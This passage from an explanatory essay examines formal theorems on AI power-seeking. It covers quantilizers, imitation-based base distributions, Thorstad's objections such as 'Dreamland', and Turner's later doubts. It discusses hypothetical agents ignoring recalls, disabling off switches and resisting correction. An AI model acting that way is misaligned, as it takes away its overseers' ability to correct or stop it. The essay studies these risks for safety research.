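Few designers would give every screen its own unrelated reward, so Turner and Tadepalli also analysed a simpler scheme. The explorer gets a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds at the end. In the first room it can get only a key, but elsewhere it can get any of the other three. If all four items have positive values, at least three times as many relabellings favour leaving as favour staying.

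A training method has to be good enough to find these outcomes. DQN, an early method for training game-playing agents, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any of these item rewards, so changing the rewards cannot change that behaviour. A method that can explore three more rooms may train the explorer to stay in the first room if a key is worth more than a sword, but it will train the explorer to leave if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods generally make agents easier to retarget and therefore more likely to seek power.

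A planner can therefore seek little power because its search is too weak to find plans that use power. This protection doesn't come from softening the final choice, and it shrinks as the search improves. Turner made a similar point about planners that know how to bring about only some outcomes. The theorem still applies to them if the plans they know that require power include copies of the ones that don't.

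### Base distributions that avoid power

The result for quantilizers requires a uniform base distribution, in which every option starts out equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that it also holds for other base distributions if every option on the larger side is at least as likely as any option on the smaller side. A model that imitates people may not meet that condition. Turner gave imitation as an example of a method biased against extreme power-seeking, because people seldom demonstrate it.

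Suppose human drivers obey a recall 99.9 percent of the time and are otherwise equally likely to end up at any of the 99 other addresses. The table shows how often a quantilizer ignores the recall, averaged over all relabellings of its score.

| Setting | Uniform base distribution | Base distribution from drivers |
|---|---|---|
| $q=0.1$ | 99% | 0.5% |
| $q=0.01$ | 99% | 5% |
| $q=0.001$ | 99% | 50% |
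| Argmax | 99% | 99% |

Changing $q$ makes no difference with the uniform distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the drivers' distribution ignores the recall at most 1 percent of the time, however bad the score is. This protection comes from the drivers' habits, so it would disappear if drivers often ignored recalls.

Exponential sampling also benefits from the drivers' habits, but it has no fixed cap, so a large enough lead in the score can still overcome them.

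Turner pointed out that repeated requests can also remove the protection, because people who get a useless plan from a quantilizer will probably ask for another. Suppose 98 percent of imitated attempts at a task achieve nothing, 1 percent succeed without interfering with the off switch, and 1 percent succeed after disabling it. A single attempt disables the switch 1 percent of the time. If people keep asking until an attempt succeeds, the chance rises to 50 percent. The base distribution therefore has to be safe both on average and among the plans that accomplish something.

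A perfect imitator is hard to misdirect because its behaviour doesn't depend on a utility function. Making $q$ smaller makes the choice depend more on the score, which restores some of the retargetability that made the other rules seek power.

### From counting goals to predicting agents

A share of relabellings is not the probability that a real AI will seek power, because designers don't choose goals at random. Many relabelled goals for a delivery van would be absurd, such as one that scores a particular car park above every customer's house. Turner and Tadepalli allow for a restricted set of plausible goals, but the swapped versions must then belong to that set too. If designers can guarantee that ignoring a recall always scores zero, the set excludes the swap that would make ignoring it attractive, and the theorem gives no reason to expect disobedience.

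One of the philosopher David Thorstad's main objections is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on relabelled versions of them. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most relabellings of a decent person's values favour one of the crimes. Adding more possible crimes increases that share, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. Thorstad's papers *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mostly discuss the 2021 theorem, but he expects many of the same problems to affect later versions.

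Training may similarly make decent values much more likely than counting relabellings would imply. Turner argued that if there are many more ways to get a goal wrong than right, designers are more likely to have got it wrong. This is a reason for caution if designers can't tell which goal they have instilled. The argument is much weaker if training reliably teaches an AI what people care about, and the theorem doesn't model training, so it can't settle whether it does. Turner and Tadepalli suggested that different rewards would give highly capable agents different internal goals, but they called this speculation. Thorstad replied that such a claim needs its own argument.

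Thorstad also objects to how outcomes are counted. Many models represent shutdown as a single state, which other outcomes easily outnumber. He imagines replacing it with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent will value all of Dreamland's states about equally and we can learn little from the number of states.

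The fruit example has the same weakness. If the robot can choose among three varieties of cherry, and the utility function may give each a different value, the robot chooses a cherry 60 percent of the time on average. If it must value all three equally, they are effectively one option. A defender of the theorem can reply that the outcomes available to a running AI differ in ways that matter for many goals, while the ways of being switched off mostly don't. That is plausible, but counting states cannot establish it because it is a claim about real goals.

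Dreamland is a more practical idea for a planner that picks evenly among good-enough plans. Designers could give such a planner many safe ways to finish a task, much as Armstrong suggested for the AI that had to make one paperclip. The safe plans would have to outnumber the power-seeking ones that the planner can find. They would also have to meet the threshold for the task, so a plan to count sheep would not help if the task is to deliver parcels.

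Thorstad also argues that keeping options open falls far short of taking over the world. In the theorem's sense, an agent that becomes able to save more whales has gained power. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity.

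Turner and Tadepalli partly agree. They say their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They also say self-protection can be desirable. For example, people would want a robot mapmaker to stop others from switching it off. But if most acceptable plans avoid shutdown, softening does little to keep the off switch working, whether or not any of those plans would harm humanity as a whole.

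Another objection is that the theorems describe agents intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model can recognize an unacceptable plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it found such a plan itself during a long task, particularly if its planner ranked plans by a faulty score.

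None of these objections makes softening look better than argmax. If we learn little about real agents by counting relabellings, that is true for both maximizers and satisficers. In that case, whether softening reduces power-seeking depends on the goal and how many of its good-enough plans require power.

### Turner's reservations

In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that because most possible goals conflict with people's, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He later became less confident about what the theorems imply and described the focus on optimal policies as misleading for AI alignment. In his view, the 2021 paper had wrongly assumed that a trained agent tries to obtain the reward used in training. Reward changes an agent's behaviour during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something else.

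A critic had raised similar concerns years earlier. The best possible behaviour in the real world is far too complicated for any agent to carry out, so the critic doubted that studying it would help to predict what real agents do. The critic also argued that a randomly initialized neural network trained on a random reward would probably learn some simple behaviour and never develop anything like a long-term goal. Turner replied that simplified models are a reasonable place to start. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the advice had made his work much less useful.

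Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2022 theorem, because the theorem doesn't require optimal behaviour. Turner thought it was more likely to apply to realistic agents, and he still considered it informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, for example by how many diamonds each plan yields. The other part of the criticism, about the goals that training produces, still applies. An agent that learned rules such as "never disable the off switch" would not rank its options only by their outcomes, so the theorem would not cover it.

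Turner and Tadepalli proved their results mathematically and did not train agents to test them. Turner suggested using simulated worlds, such as the video game Minecraft, to test whether training can be retargeted. Researchers could reward agents for reaching different parts of the map and see whether changing the reward changes where they go. He expected weak agents to wander near the starting point whatever the reward, and capable agents to first do whatever makes distant places easier to reach, such as taming a horse.

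That test varies the goal and the quality of training. To measure the effect of softening, researchers would also have to vary the rule for the final choice while keeping the goals and candidate plans the same, and record how often each rule picks a plan that begins by gaining power.
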